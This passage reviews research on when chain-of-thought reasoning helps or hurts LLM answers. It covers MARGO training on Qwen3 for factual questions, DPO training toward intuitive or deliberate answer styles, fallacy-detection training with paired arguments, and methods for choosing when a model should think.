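Comparing a model's answers with and without thinking can also show where its reasoning does harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, asked Qwen3 models the TriviaQA questions in both modes and counted the answers that changed. The table shows percentages of all questions.

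| Model size (parameters) | Wrong, then right with thinking | Right, then wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 14 billion | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 32 billion | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Thinking helped every model overall, but it overturned about one in seven of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct direct answers. One question asked which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of these reversals are probably random.

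The researchers' training method, MARGO, is a variant of GRPO. For each question:

1. The model writes six attempts with thinking and two without.
2. A judge model compares each answer with the known one and gives it 1 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't. A correctly formatted reply earns 0.05 more.
3. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation over all eight attempts, and uses them to find each attempt's advantage.

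In ordinary GRPO, a thinking attempt competes only with other thinking attempts, so it can look good in a bad group. Here it also competes with direct answers. Leaving out the standard deviation, the expected advantage of a thinking attempt with reward R is

(R − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N),

where μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with and without thinking, and α is the share of thinking attempts, 0.75. Suppose the model is right 40 percent of the time with thinking and 90 percent without. Then μ_T is −0.2 and μ_N is 0.8, ignoring the format bonus. A right thinking attempt gets 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95, and a wrong one gets −0.8 − 0.25 = −1.05.

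This derivation doesn't fully explain why the method works. The prompt determines whether the model thinks, so the −0.25 applies equally to every thinking attempt at that question. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, an equal push against all of them cancels out on average. Any benefit must come from other parts of the method, such as the division by the standard deviation or the direct attempts that the model also trains on.

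Even so, the method raised average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 22.8 to 25.5 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6 to 29.6 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary GRPO with the same data reached 23.3 and 27.9 percent. Mathematics scores also rose slightly.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on questions where one mode did much better than the other. Training on the same number of randomly selected questions brought almost no gain. To find 5,660 suitable questions for the smaller model, they had to collect 12 attempts at each of 76,523 questions, about 920,000 in total.

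The MARGO paper describes its method as a way to reduce hallucination but measures only accuracy. The judge could mark an answer as "not attempted", but the scoring treated that as wrong, so training penalized "I don't know" as heavily as a false statement. This may have made the model more willing to guess.

### Training towards either style

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to train a preference for System 1 or System 2 directly. Their dataset has 2,000 questions covering ten mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. An expert wrote one example for each shortcut, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of them.

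One question is whether a fasting diet works. The System 1 answer is that it obviously does, because celebrities swear by it and it wouldn't be so popular otherwise. The System 2 answer is that it depends on scientific evidence and a person's health. The researchers kept both kinds of answer about the same length, 82 and 84 tokens on average, so that a model couldn't learn a preference for length.

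They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one kind or the other, using DPO and a similar method, SimPO. The table shows how much Llama's accuracy changed after DPO, in percentage points, on some of the ten tests.

| Test | Trained on System 2 answers | Trained on System 1 answers |
|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | +7.4 | −1.7 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | +3.7 | −13.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +0.9 | −1.5 |
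| Last letters (symbolic) | +2.2 | −0.2 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0 | +1.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | −6.7 | +0.7 |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that System 2 training suits arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and System 1 training suits common sense. The arithmetic result is fairly consistent. The gains from System 1 training are small enough to be due to chance, and most of its advantage over System 2 training on StrategyQA comes from the 6.7-point loss after System 2 training. With SimPO, that loss was only 0.2 points.

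When the researchers mixed the two kinds of answer in different proportions, accuracy changed gradually, which fits a single system better than two separate modes. Models with System 2 training also hedged more, while those with System 1 training committed to answers sooner on common-sense questions.

"System 1" here refers to a style of answer, not to answering directly, since both versions write text before their final choice. The study didn't test fallacies, although the diet answer clearly appeals to popularity. A model that learns to prefer such answers may well become more tolerant of bad arguments.

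### Training on pairs of arguments

The clearest training result for fallacies doesn't involve deliberation. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, one valid and one fallacious, with nearly the same wording. In the valid argument of one pair, a plant dies because it had no sunlight for two weeks. In the fallacious one, it dies shortly after someone plays a rock song, so the music must have killed it. Both arguments use causal language, so a model can't tell them apart by looking for it.

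Singh added the pairs to the CoCoLoFa training data and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier that returns a label without writing any reasoning. The test set had 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60 percent of the valid ones contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say".

| Training data | Valid arguments flagged (%) | Fallacies missed (%) |
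|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 64.0 | 16.0 |
| With the pairs included once | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| With the pairs included three times | 26.7 | 4.7 |

False alarms fell from 96 to 40 arguments, and the classifier also missed fewer fallacies, so it hadn't simply become more lenient. It worked in a single pass, so better examples can remove errors that look like hasty judgement. On CoCoLoFa's own test, F1 rose only from 86.2 to 86.6 percent, so that benchmark alone would have shown almost no benefit.

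Singh trained each version only once, and the classifier still missed some appeals to pity and some arguments that mistake sequence for cause. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 9.3 percent of the valid arguments as fallacies when given a tuned prompt and 54 percent when asked a plain question, so the trained classifier is mainly useful when nobody can control the prompt. Singh measured only fallacy detection, using a classifier that outputs a label, so the results can't show whether practice on fallacies improves reasoning in general.

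### Training a model to choose when to think

Since thinking corrects some answers and spoils others, a model that knew when to think could do better than one that always does. Cheng and colleagues' HaluSearch has a switch of this kind, but it saved time at the cost of most of the accuracy gain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of learning the choice, all with the same training questions as MARGO:

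- A small separate classifier reads the question and predicts whether the model should think.
- The model learns from examples, which contain a trace where thinking had helped and an empty one where it hadn't.
- The model learns the choice through reinforcement learning, using a method that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2025 to save computation on mathematics.

The table shows average accuracy over the six sets of factual questions, in percent.

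| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 20.3 | 25.7 |
| Always think | 22.8 | 27.6 |
| Separate classifier chooses | 21.5 | 26.6 |
| Model learns from examples | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Model learns by reinforcement | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| MARGO | 25.5 | 29.6 |

None of the three methods clearly beat a model that always thinks. Choosing perfectly when to think would have let the 8-billion-parameter model get 63.9 percent of TriviaQA right, compared with 56.4 percent for thinking every time, but part of that gap is luck that no method could predict.

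Choosing when to deliberate is probably hard because the right choice depends on what the model's weights contain, which can't be determined from the wording of a question. The classifier, for instance, has no access to the larger model's internal state. Choosing by type of task should be easier, since written steps reliably improve arithmetic.

Learning to choose may still be worthwhile for its original purpose, saving computation. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,090 tokens per TriviaQA question and was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than when it answered directly. A developer who can't use that much computation on every question could accept slightly lower accuracy to get shorter replies.
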